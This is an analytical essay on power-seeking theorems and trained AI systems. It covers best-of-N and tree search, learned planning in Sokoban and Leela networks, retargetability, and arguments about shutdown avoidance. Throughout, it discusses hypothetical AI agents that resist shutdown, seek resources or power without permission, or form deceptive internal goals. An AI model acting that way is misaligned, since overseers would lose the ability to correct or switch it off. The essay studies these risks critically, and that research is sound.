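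Much smaller models were more fragile. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe positions, with rewards based on the exact solution. The models chose a best move at most 8% of the time before training and 27% to 76% of the time after it, depending on the model and setup. But the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when it received the board as a text diagram instead of a description in words. The trained models also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of a board only 57% of the time. Some of that inconsistency may be harmless, since a position can have several equally good moves.

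Nagar and Tan also gave the models boards that can't arise in a real game. The models' internal activations clearly distinguished these boards from legal ones, yet the models kept playing as usual. A network can thus contain information that a situation is unusual without using it to choose its actions.

### What board games leave out

The gap between a trained policy and perfect play is unusually easy to measure in games because the rules are fixed and the rewards are exact. A chess player can't change what counts as checkmate or persuade a grader that it won. Outside games, a policy may face situations that its designers never listed, and the reward may be a person's fallible judgment. We therefore can't infer from good results in board games how close training would bring a policy to the optimum in those conditions.

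The players in these studies also trained only to win, so the results don't show how their behaviour would change if designers rewarded a different outcome instead. The theorems' counting argument depends on how behaviour responds to such changes in reward.

No move in these games lets someone switch the player off. The closest is passing in Go, which can end the game, and KataGo without search passed even when doing so made it lose. But the program can then start another game with all the same options, whereas shutdown in the theorems is permanent.

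## Whether search and planning bring optimal-policy reasoning back

Leela's strong network made 67 times fewer endgame mistakes when it searched before moving, although the search didn't change the network. Policy-gradient training can strengthen only actions that an agent has already taken. But a system that generates several plans, scores them and carries out the best one can choose a plan that no past reward has strengthened.

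Search also fixes the step where the Pac-Man proof failed for trained systems, because a searching system's choice can change when the utilities change. The network trained on the two-armed slot machine kept choosing the left arm after someone swapped the payouts, but a system that looked up both payouts before each pull would switch arms at once. If more capable systems search more, the theorems might describe them fairly well even if reinforcement learning only builds habits.

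### Picking the best of many plans

The simplest form of search is best-of-N selection. The system samples N plans from its base policy, a scorer rates them, and the system carries out the highest-rated plan. For a language model, the base policy is the model itself. The scorer might be another model that predicts human approval, or a program that runs tests on code.

Suppose the highest-scoring plan involves gaining resources, such as extra computing power, and the base policy proposes it once in 1,000 tries. The probability that best-of-N selects it is the probability that it turns up at least once:

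$$1-(1-0.001)^N.$$

The chance that the plan appears at least once in N samples is about 10% at N = 100, 50% at about N = 700, 63% at N = 1,000 and nearly 100% at N = 10,000. Drawing more samples raises this chance without any further training of the network.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the scorer ranks this plan first. Independence can fail if the model generates the plan only when it interprets the task in a certain way. Suppose it interprets one task in ten that way, and on those tasks one sample in 100 contains the plan. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but no amount of sampling can select the plan on more than a tenth of tasks. The scorer can also fail, for example if one sample in 10,000 is a worthless plan to which it mistakenly gives the top rating.

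| Samples | Both assumptions hold | Plan comes up on only a tenth of tasks | One sample in 10,000 fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 57% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 37% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | Nearly 0% |

With the faulty scorer, more search improves results at first and then worsens them, because a large enough sample almost always includes the plan that exploits the fault. This decline doesn't guarantee safety, since a scorer's mistakes could favour harmful plans as easily as useless ones.

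The example assumes that the best plan involves gaining resources. The theorems are supposed to explain why that might often be true, and a version of Pac-Man shows how search could make their reasoning apply again. Suppose a badly trained Pac-Man proposes running into the ghost 98% of the time and eating each of two fruits 1% of the time. Averaged over the six ways of assigning utilities to these three outcomes, he survives 2% of the time if he acts on a single proposal and 9% if he picks the best of ten. With 100 proposals he survives half the time, and with 1,000 he survives two-thirds of the time, as an optimal player would. As the number of proposals grows, his survival rate depends less on his trained habits and more on how many of the six assignments make survival optimal, which is what the theorems count.

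That result depends on the 1% figures. If the best plan were as rare as the five-step solution, which appears once in ten billion attempts, best-of-N would need about seven billion samples for a 50% chance of finding it.

### Tree search and learned models

Unlike best-of-N, which scores only complete plans, tree search builds plans one move at a time and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's search visits a move more often if the network gives it a higher initial probability, called the prior, or predicts a better result from it. Leela then plays the move with the most visits. A strong move with a very low prior may therefore get few visits.

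Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities to match how often the search visited each move. The gains can compound quickly. Suppose a policy proposes the resource-gaining plan once in 1,000 tries, and developers train it to imitate the choices of a best-of-100 search. If it imitates them perfectly, it now proposes the plan about 10% of the time. After a second round, it proposes the plan almost every time. The resulting behaviour is still a habit that training strengthened, consistent with the reinforcement-history view, but the search determined which habit was strengthened. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on checkable problems does something similar for language models, by training them on the chains of reasoning that succeeded.

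A chess program is given the rules, so it can compute the exact position that follows each move. In most environments, a system has to learn a model that predicts the effects of its actions. Agents that plan with a model are called model-based, and agents that learn which actions to take without one are called model-free. In *Thinker* (2023), Chung, Anokhin and Krueger gave an agent a learned model to plan with in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning still improved the agent's performance significantly at the end of training, so the agent had not learned to act as well without it.

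Learned models are less reliable away from familiar behaviour. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model that predicts how valuable situations are without reproducing what they look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve on the current policy. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, adds that more accurate models often don't lead to better actions, because developers train the model for accuracy and the policy for reward. Training history therefore still affects planning, because it determines which consequences the agent predicts well. For example, an agent may plan badly around a shutdown switch if it has never been near one.

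### What number a planner maximises

Some critics of Turner's argument think it overlooks planners. *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?*, a reply to him in an online debate, argues that AlphaZero and MuZero outperform every model-free Go program its author knows of, and that model-free agents tend to be even easier to exploit. If the most capable systems are planners, Turner's essay about model-free policy gradients may have little bearing on them.

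Turner answered that the essay's lesson isn't limited to the model-free case. He accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion, as in AIXI. He denies that AlphaZero as a whole is such a system.

A program that follows every line of play to its end and adds up the actual rewards optimises reward, and a complete enough search would give it an optimal policy. AlphaZero's search, however, usually stops long before the end of the game and maximises a network's estimate of the chance of winning. Past rewards shaped that estimate, so it should be accurate in familiar positions, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere, as KataGo's was in the ring positions.

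The critics are right that a planner can do things that no habit would produce, and that the reward then matters more directly than Turner's account of policy gradients suggests. But their objection applies only to systems with an explicit search, and most of those maximise predicted reward. Such a system would resist shutdown if its scorer gave low ratings to plans that end in shutdown. If the scorer has learned nothing about shutdown, we can't infer those ratings from the true reward for staying on.

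*When is reward ever the optimization target* includes a further objection that applies even to model-free training. Such training may produce a network that contains a model-based algorithm, which would plan and perhaps pursue reward even though nobody built a planner into it.

### Learned optimisation in Sokoban

Training searches over possible networks, and the network it finds may itself run a search. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. Its goal can differ from the training reward because training acts directly on the network's behavior, not on its goal.

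This idea is compatible with Turner's account of reward. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, argued in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that their 2019 paper already contained the post's main point. He said their story about deception makes sense only if reward reinforces computations already in the network. In that story, a network behaves well because it understands how training works, and training strengthens the computations that produce this behavior. A history of reinforcement could therefore produce a planner with a goal of its own.

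No examples of mesa-optimizers existed in 2019, but researchers have since found some evidence of planning inside networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of model-free training. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated their consequences and acted on them.

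The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to predict future moves from the network's internal values. For each square, the probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

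To check that these routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's internal values to favour the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% after random edits. This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which a plan improved.

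Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found grids of internal values, called path channels, that record which way a box or the agent will move from each square. Erasing the contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels the network solved by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other 37 channels. Other parts of the network extend each route a square at a time. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and delete it. Making the route-extending connections 40% stronger enabled the network, which had trained on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 level.

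Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They also found a small difference between the values the network learned and its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for each step, but the values in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route. The network generally picks the shorter route because that route connects first. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that an internal planner can do well in training without representing the reward it was trained on.

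### Look-ahead in Leela

Sokoban has simple rules, so planning might be unusually easy for a network to learn there. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela's network with its external search turned off. They used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

In one experiment, the researchers made a small change to the board in each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and recorded the network's internal values for the altered board. They then copied the values for one square into the network's calculation for the original board. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land, after the opponent's reply, should already affect its choice of first move. In one of the later layers, copying the values for that square lowered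 the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Copying the values for whichever of the 61 squares with no special role had the largest effect in each puzzle would, on average, have lowered a probability of 50% only to about 37%.

They also traced how the information travels. One component carries it from the square of that later move back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's later move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

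These experiments covered difficult puzzles and followed a single line of play, so they didn't show that Leela's network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network considers several lines and can process information up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies a great deal with the position.

### A planner's own outcomes

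Turner conceded that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, but he still thinks the theorems are informative about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". The ontology is the set of things and outcomes that a planner distinguishes, and the utility function is whatever the planner uses to rank them.

When someone puts a target in a new place, the Sokoban network plans a route there without retraining. But if developers began to reward it for pushing boxes into corners, it would presumably keep planning routes to the targets until training changed it. Its plans follow its learned goal as an optimal policy follows the reward, but they don't follow the training reward.

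On Turner's reading, the theorems must count outcomes that the planner itself tells apart. Survival is best in two-thirds of the assignments for a Pac-Man that distinguishes death, cherries and apples, but in only half for one that distinguishes just death and fruit. As far as anyone knows, the Sokoban network has no representation of being switched off, so the theorems give no prediction about how it would respond to shutdown, however well it plans.

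This helps with the objection, raised by Filan's "game over" screen and Thorstad's Dreamland, that the theorems' results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. A real planner has its own way of dividing the world, which researchers could try to measure. If a planner treats all of Dreamland's states as equivalent, it has one outcome there, however many states a modeller might count.

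The relevant policy is now the one that is optimal for the learned goal, so high training reward is neither necessary nor sufficient for the theorems to apply. The key-collecting agent might meet the theorems' conditions without earning high reward, and a huge table of memorised moves could earn the maximum reward without having a goal.

The regret bound still holds if we measure regret and losses by the learned goal, and planning may lower regret in the rare situations where training pressure is weakest. A planner can act well in a situation it wasn't trained on if its model and scorer are accurate. This is probably the best argument for the gap-closing claim, because a shutdown choice is likely to be one of those rare situations.

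Turner's claim doesn't answer Ngo's question of which goals training tends to produce. It also assumes that the planner controls what the system does, which isn't always true.

### When habit overrules look-ahead

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's network often ranks the correct move first in a middle layer but then plays a different one. They showed this by converting the internal values after each of its 15 layers into a choice of move, as if the network ended there. Using roughly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was "forgotten" this way, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

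Look-ahead was still working in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the player's later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interfering with the component that carries information back from that move still lowered the probability of the correct move. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing material, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is sensible in most games, but in these positions it makes the network miss a winning move, and in nearly half of them a forced checkmate.

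To test whether caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had missed before and fail 129 that it had solved, so caution does sometimes help.

The training objective doesn't explain these mistakes, because the search that generates training data gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average when run on the forgotten puzzles. Positions like these had probably never come up in training. In 97% of cases, the network's predictions also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two positions would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. With enough external search, Leela finds the solutions, but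 the network's caution lowers the prior of the winning move, which makes the search take longer.

Defenders of the reinforcement-history view can cite these results as evidence that even a network with a working planner may act on habit in unfamiliar situations, so finding a planner inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do. Defenders of the gap-closing claim can answer that external search overcame the habit. If a system's only protection against resisting shutdown is a habit of not proposing resistance, adding search weakens that protection. In the best-of-N example, reducing the rate of a dangerous plan from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 cuts the chance of selecting it at N = 1,000 from 63% to 1%, but the chance returns to 63% at N = 100,000.

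A powerful search can also be narrow. Leela can examine millions of positions without considering the computer's power switch, because it searches only legal chess moves. More search brings its chess closer to optimal but doesn't change how it would respond to shutdown. The argument is more relevant to an agent that can run programs, send messages and plan about its own operation.

### How much extra thinking helps

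Extra computation helps most where a quick choice can do lasting damage. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study by Taufeeque and others, made the network wait at the start of a level so that it could compute for longer before moving. Waiting helped most on levels with long solutions, and it prevented some early pushes that would have made the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues report that ten rounds of computation on the opening position raised the solve rate of this type of network by 4.7%, a modest gain overall. Bush and colleagues showed that the plans themselves improved during such pauses. They also found that the benefit of waiting appeared in training at about the same time as the internal plans, which suggests that the network uses the extra time to plan.

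Language models can search in the text they write before answering. A model may try one approach, find an error and start again, so a single long answer can contain several candidate plans. Sandmann and colleagues mention the view that such models are policies guiding a search through possible chains of thought. The pass@$k$ results showed that repeated attempts can reveal a lot of ability that a single answer misses, but pass@$k$ counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Using that ability in practice requires the model or a separate checker to identify the right attempt, which is much easier in mathematics than in planning how to run a business.

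Long reasoning differs from best-of-N in ways that could make power-seeking plans more or less likely. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a model that misreads the task may pursue the same mistake for thousands of words. Habits can also interfere. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which language models had correct answers in their middle layers, but the final layers replaced them because the prompt contained false examples or the model tended to agree with the user.

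On the other hand, a reasoning model doesn't have to find a resource-gaining plan by chance. It can work out what would help with almost any version of the task, and money, access or computing power are fairly obvious answers. If this reasoning raised the rate of the resource-gaining plan from one in 1,000 to one in ten, ten samples would be enough to select it 65% of the time. The same reasoning could also show that the developers would object, but whether that matters depends on the scorer. If the scorer can recognise plans that take resources without permission and gives them low ratings, a longer search will select fewer of them.

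## Whether better training procedures are easier to steer toward power-seeking outcomes

A system that searches over plans can find ones that training never reinforced, but the theorems still apply only if it chooses the best one. Turner and Tadepalli set out to remove that requirement. The counting argument in the Pac-Man example needs only retargetability, which means that a procedure's choices change when the utilities change. Any retargetable procedure can therefore replace the optimal player in the proof, even one that plays badly. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more capable training procedures are more retargetable. If so, greater capability could make power-seeking more common without bringing any trained policy close to optimal.

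### What retargetability means

Suppose a procedure takes a setting $\theta$ and produces an outcome. The setting might be a utility function, the reward function for a training run, or the position of a dial. Let $A$ be a set of outcomes, such as death, and $B$ another, such as the two fruits. The probabilities that the outcome falls in $A$ and in $B$ are $p(A \mid \theta)$ and $p(B \mid \theta)$.

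The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ moves it to $B$ whenever it favours $A$. For every $\theta$,

$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; p(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < p(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

A Pac-Man who picks the ending with the highest utility meets this condition, and the argument from his table applies to any other procedure that does. In every orbit, the procedure favours $B$ under at least as many settings as it favours $A$.

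More permutations can give a larger majority. A procedure is $n$-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, one can choose $n$ permutations that meet these conditions:

- Each permutation moves the procedure to $B$ from every setting that favours $A$.
- The permuted settings all belong to the range of settings under consideration.
- Two different permutations never lead to the same setting, even from different starting points.

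Turner and Tadepalli prove by counting that at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit then favour $B$ as favour $A$. If $k$ settings favour $A$, each of the $n$ permutations turns them into $k$ distinct settings that favour $B$. Different permutations never lead to the same setting, so together they give $nk$ settings that favour $B$. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit therefore favours $B$ or is neutral between the two.

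The result fails if different permutations can lead to the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli give an example in which death and two fruits have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and Pac-Man dies under three of the six possible assignments. From each of those three, swapping death's utility with either fruit's saves him, so he seems twofold retargetable. But the six swaps lead to only three different assignments, each of them twice, so the ratio of survival to death is one to one instead of two to one.

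### Players that do not maximise

With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, very different players tend to survive. The table shows how many assignments make each player more likely to survive, more likely to die, or equally likely to do either.

| How Pac-Man chooses his ending | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
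| Picks at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always dies | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The player who seeks the worst ending survives as often as the one who seeks the best, so the result doesn't depend on wanting high utility. The player who accepts any ending worth at least 3 also meets the theorem's condition, but only because ties count as neutral. He is more likely to survive than to die under only two of the six assignments.

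The random player ignores utilities, so nobody could steer him. He still counts as retargetable because the condition applies only when a player favours death, which he never does. Retargetability in this sense is weaker than ordinary steerability. It requires that a procedure that favours $A$ can be moved to $B$, so a procedure that always favours $B$ qualifies automatically. Only the stubborn player, who dies whatever the utilities are, fails the condition.

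The random player picks an ending at random, but he also has the skill to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" proves a general version of the result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes procedures that usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones, and procedures that draw several options at random and take the best. Trained systems don't meet this condition, because some outcomes are much easier for them to find than others, regardless of utility.

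The badly trained Pac-Man from the discussion of search proposes running into the ghost 98% of the time. If he picks the best of ten proposals, he is more likely to die than to survive under all six assignments, so he is as unsteerable as the stubborn player. If he picks the best of 100, he is more likely to survive under four of the six. More search has made him retargetable, even though he proposes running into the ghost just as often.

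### Montezuma's Revenge

To see whether learning has a similar effect, Turner and Tadepalli consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare. Here $\theta$ is the reward function, and the procedure is the whole training process that turns it into a policy. Retargetability is thus a property of the training process, and power-seeking of the policy it produces. Leaving the first room is analogous to surviving in Pac-Man, since most of the game lies beyond that room.

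Turner and Tadepalli begin with the opening move, where the player has five actions. A simple learner tries them over 100 rounds. It usually repeats the action that has given the most reward so far, explores with probability $\varepsilon$, and finally settles on the best action it has found. The chance that it never tries the best one is at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^{100}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, this bound is about 0.6%, whereas after only ten rounds it would be 60%. They prove that the learner is fourfold retargetable from any one action to the other four. The proof therefore covers a system that learns, though it has only one choice to learn.

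Whether most reward functions favour survival also depends on what the rewards attach to. Suppose the agent will die at the opening move unless it climbs down the ladder. Most reward functions then favour one of the four fatal moves if rewards attach to actions, but favour climbing down if rewards attach to where the agent ends up. Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability over actions "less concerning, but also less practically useful". A developer who rewards an AI system for following a procedure, and not for its results, may be closer to rewarding actions in this sense.

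They then consider what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since the agent may be in other rooms with other combinations of points and items. For an agent that always reaches the screen with the highest reward, they prove that at least $n$ times as many reward functions in each orbit lead it to leave the room as to stay, where $n$ is the number of outside screens divided by the number of inside screens, rounded down. But nobody can run the exhaustive search through sequences of 1,000 moves that finding that screen would take.

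Turner and Tadepalli consider a more realistic case in which the agent gets a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch or amulet it holds at the end of an episode. They say that DQN, which DeepMind used to master many other Atari games in 2015, cannot train an agent to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. The agent therefore never receives a reward from outside the room, and swapping the values of the items can't change where it ends up.

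Next they imagine an algorithm that can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. An agent that explores can also finish with a sword, or with both items. Suppose the items have different positive values. If training produces an agent that stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, because the agent knows how to get the sword. Swapping the two values makes the agent leave to get the sword, so the algorithm is simply retargetable away from the first room.

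This argument assumes that the agent has explored the other rooms and remembers the way, which is the hard part. The swap is needed only for an agent that settles for one item. An agent that earned the maximum reward would leave under any positive values, because having both items always beats having only the key. Simple retargetability guarantees no more than an even split between leaving and staying. Four item values can be arranged in only 24 ways, so this kind of reward could never produce a majority of millions to one, however well the agent explored.

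Go-Explore is a later algorithm that returns to promising places it has reached and explores from there. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable, because it can discover more of the possible inventories and store how to reach them. This is an informed guess, as they write only that it is "probably" good at exploring with such rare rewards. They also expect greater retargetability from planning algorithms that can reliably find high-scoring combinations of items.

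### From capability to steerability, and from steerability to power

Turner and Tadepalli prove the counting theorem and its application to the simple players, the five-action learner and the exhaustive searcher. They only speculate that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable. They also call the step to advanced AI speculative, since it relies on different rewards instilling different internal goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs a detailed argument. He adds that it isn't clear how the results extend to a more sophisticated agent that weighs reasons for and against shutting down.

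A modest link between capability and retargetability is still plausible. Better exploration and faster learning each remove a common reason why moving the reward has no effect. But high performance doesn't require retargetability, as the example of the superb player of a single game showed.

The step from retargetability to power-seeking is harder to justify. If a training process follows the reward closely, developers can use it to train compliance as well as resistance. Better training can therefore increase the share of possible reward functions that lead to power-seeking while giving developers more control over the result. Counting all these reward functions equally assumes that the corresponding rewards or goals are equally likely, which the proof doesn't support.

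Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that people may want an AI system that shares their interests, such as a robot that makes maps, to avoid deactivation. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to partly observable environments with infinitely many states, which include much of the real world.

### Goals that fit the training

Training constrains what a system learns, so its goal is not a random pick from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this. They assume that the agent's learned goal is a reward function, and that it is drawn at random from the training-compatible goal set, with every member equally likely. This set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are the best available.

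The video game CoinRun shows why the set can contain very different goals. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the trained agent faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down. The other actions lead to further states, none of which the agent visited in training. Training does not constrain how the learned goal rewards these states, so swapping their rewards turns one compatible goal into another without changing anything the agent did in training.

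The proof compares shutdown with recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to. The agent receives the shutdown reward once, but it receives a recurrent state's reward on every visit. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to a recurrent state. If shutdown is best under some goal, its reward $r_{\text{off}}$ must be at least $V$ times the recurrent state's reward $r_{\text{on}}$. If $V$ is greater than 1 and rewards are not negative, shutdown therefore has the higher reward.

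Swapping the two rewards makes staying on better, because the recurrent state now gives the higher reward, $r_{\text{off}}$, $V$ times over, while shutdown gives $r_{\text{on}}$ once. Each recurrent state with $V$ above 1 provides a different swap, so $n$ such states make the agent $n$-fold retargetable away from shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is then at least as good as shutting down in at least $n/(n+1)$ of each orbit, or at least 90% with nine suitable recurrent states.

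The number of suitable states depends on how far-sighted the goal is. If the agent can reach a state in $k$ steps and then stay there, $V$ is $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. This exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away with a discount rate of 0.9, and up to 459 steps away with a rate of 0.99.

### Where optimality comes back in

Krakovna and Kramar define the trained policy as one that is optimal on the training data. But the shutdown choice arises in a state outside that data, where a high training return doesn't guarantee any particular behavior. In their proof, they nevertheless compare the returns of the two options at that state and conclude that the agent takes the better one. The result therefore no longer requires a policy that is optimal for the training reward in general, but it still assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a state it has never encountered.

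A moderately competent agent would probably still avoid shutdown. Suppose $V$ is 10 and the swap has given the recurrent state a reward of 10, so that shutdown's reward is below 10. The agent can earn a total of 100 by staying on, and even with a fifth of the possible visits it would earn 20, more than it would get from shutdown. This assumes that the agent's goal determines its choice and that no habit overrides the goal, as caution overrode the look-ahead in Leela's network.

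Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and hope future work will relax some of them and investigate how likely they are to hold. The table lists these six along with the other assumptions that the proof and definitions require, and gives the likely effect of rising capability on each.

| Assumption | Likely effect of rising capability |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Disputed |
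| Its behaviour in training is optimal for that goal | Truer on tasks that training covers well |
| Every compatible goal is equally likely | No clear effect |
| It acts optimally for the goal in the new situation | Truer, if its planning carries over |
| The goal gives enough weight to later rewards | Perhaps truer, if developers train on longer tasks |
| The new situation leads to no state from training | Less true, as training covers more |
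| No reward is negative, and shutdown pays only once | No clear effect |
| There are finitely many states and actions | No effect |

Greater capability mainly makes the assumptions about competence easier to satisfy. The assumption of a completely new situation becomes harder to satisfy, because developers usually train more capable systems on a wider range of situations. Wider training also removes goals from the compatible set. If developers had moved the coin around during CoinRun training, an agent that learned to follow it would not have fitted the goal of reaching the end of the level. Training that included shutdown choices and taught the agent to comply would rule out any goal that favours resisting in those situations, but it would not constrain rewards in situations that training didn't cover.

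Changing the assumption about the sign of the rewards can reverse the result. Suppose every state, including shutdown, carries a penalty of between 1 and 10, and the discount rate is 0.99. The total discounted penalty is at most 10 for shutting down and at least 100 for staying on forever. Shutdown is therefore better than staying on under every permutation of the penalties. An agent whose only goal was to avoid penalties would try to shut down, and a more competent agent would be better at doing so.

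The argument also depends on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. In the three-room example from Turner and colleagues, the agent receives it at every step. In that case, swapping rewards might not make a distant recurrent state better than shutdown, because the agent would start receiving the shutdown reward sooner. This problem shrinks as the discount rate approaches 1.

### Turner's objection

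Turner objected to this result in an online exchange with Krakovna. He argued that it doesn't apply to the trained policy networks he cares about, such as language models, because it assumes a random compatible goal. Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, but replied that the paper was about standard reinforcement learning and not meant to cover language models, though some version of the result might hold for fine-tuned ones. One formal obstacle is that fine-tuning often penalizes moving too far from the original model, and the proof doesn't include this penalty.

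Turner's main evidence came from the maze-solving network. Its training reward did not constrain the value of squares outside the region where the cheese had always been. A compatible goal could, for example, reward only the bottom-left square in a new maze. Most such goals would lead the network to neither the cheese nor the top right, yet it mostly went to one or the other. Before seeing the results, Turner had predicted that it would pursue things that had gone along with reward in training, and this was much more accurate than a prediction based on what most compatible goals would reward.

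Another participant pointed out that a policy can be optimal for some reward function without representing one internally. Turner answered that people can nearly always find such a function after seeing the behaviour, but that this doesn't help predict it.

Krakovna replied that the paper's claim is only that power-seeking is common among compatible goals, and that it isn't meant to predict behaviour in general. She expected an agent that pursued the correlates of past reward to seek power too. Turner also expected instrumental convergence from agents with context-dependent goals, but he disagreed that this theorem gave a valid reason to expect it.

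Turner's evidence counts strongly against a random draw, at least for this network. Krakovna may still be right about agents that pursue something like cheese, since an agent that has been switched off can't get it. But that reasoning is the older, informal argument that staying on is useful for most purposes. It doesn't rely on the $n/(n+1)$ figure, which holds only if compatible goals count equally.

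### Thorstad's objection to counting permutations

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted ones. As support, he imagines an agent in the three-room environment that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will shut down. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a state in either room, an agent with the new values will go to that room instead.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad distinguishes two readings of a claim about most reward functions. The claim could be about an agent that is unsure what its reward is, but such an agent has already taken its uncertainty into account and has no further reason to consider permutations of it. Or the claim could mean that the designers or the environment might easily have been different, and that training would then have produced an agent with permuted values. Thorstad thinks the second reading needs an argument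 that designers have very little ability to steer training away from catastrophic rewards.

Thorstad's 2026 paper illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Permuting these values gives someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from half to three-quarters, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

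Turner and Tadepalli can answer part of this. Their theorem concerns training processes, so a permutation represents training with a different reward, not changing the goals of an agent that is already trained. This reading, which is about designers and environments, is coherent, but it still needs some reason to think that developers might actually use the permuted rewards.

Krakovna and Kramar give a better answer because they hold the training behaviour fixed. Applied to Thorstad's example, their approach would permute only the values of choices he had never faced and leave his habit of helping old ladies unchanged. On this approach, designers' good judgement about the training reward gives no protection in situations that training didn't cover.

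Thorstad's argument also challenges this answer. Someone who has learned why robbery is wrong doesn't have arbitrary views about crimes he has never had a chance to commit. Thorstad expects a highly intelligent system to learn moral values well enough, even from imperfect training data, to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. If he is right, what a system learns in training limits its goals outside training, and the proof can't freely exchange the rewards of unvisited states. Greater capability would then weaken the result, because more capable systems would extend the intended values to more new situations.

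However, a system can understand those values without acting on them. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad accepts that someone could argue that highly intelligent systems will understand why disempowering humanity is wrong without being moved by it, but he insists that this claim needs an argument. The permutation count can't provide one because it starts by assuming that the values of unvisited states are free to vary.

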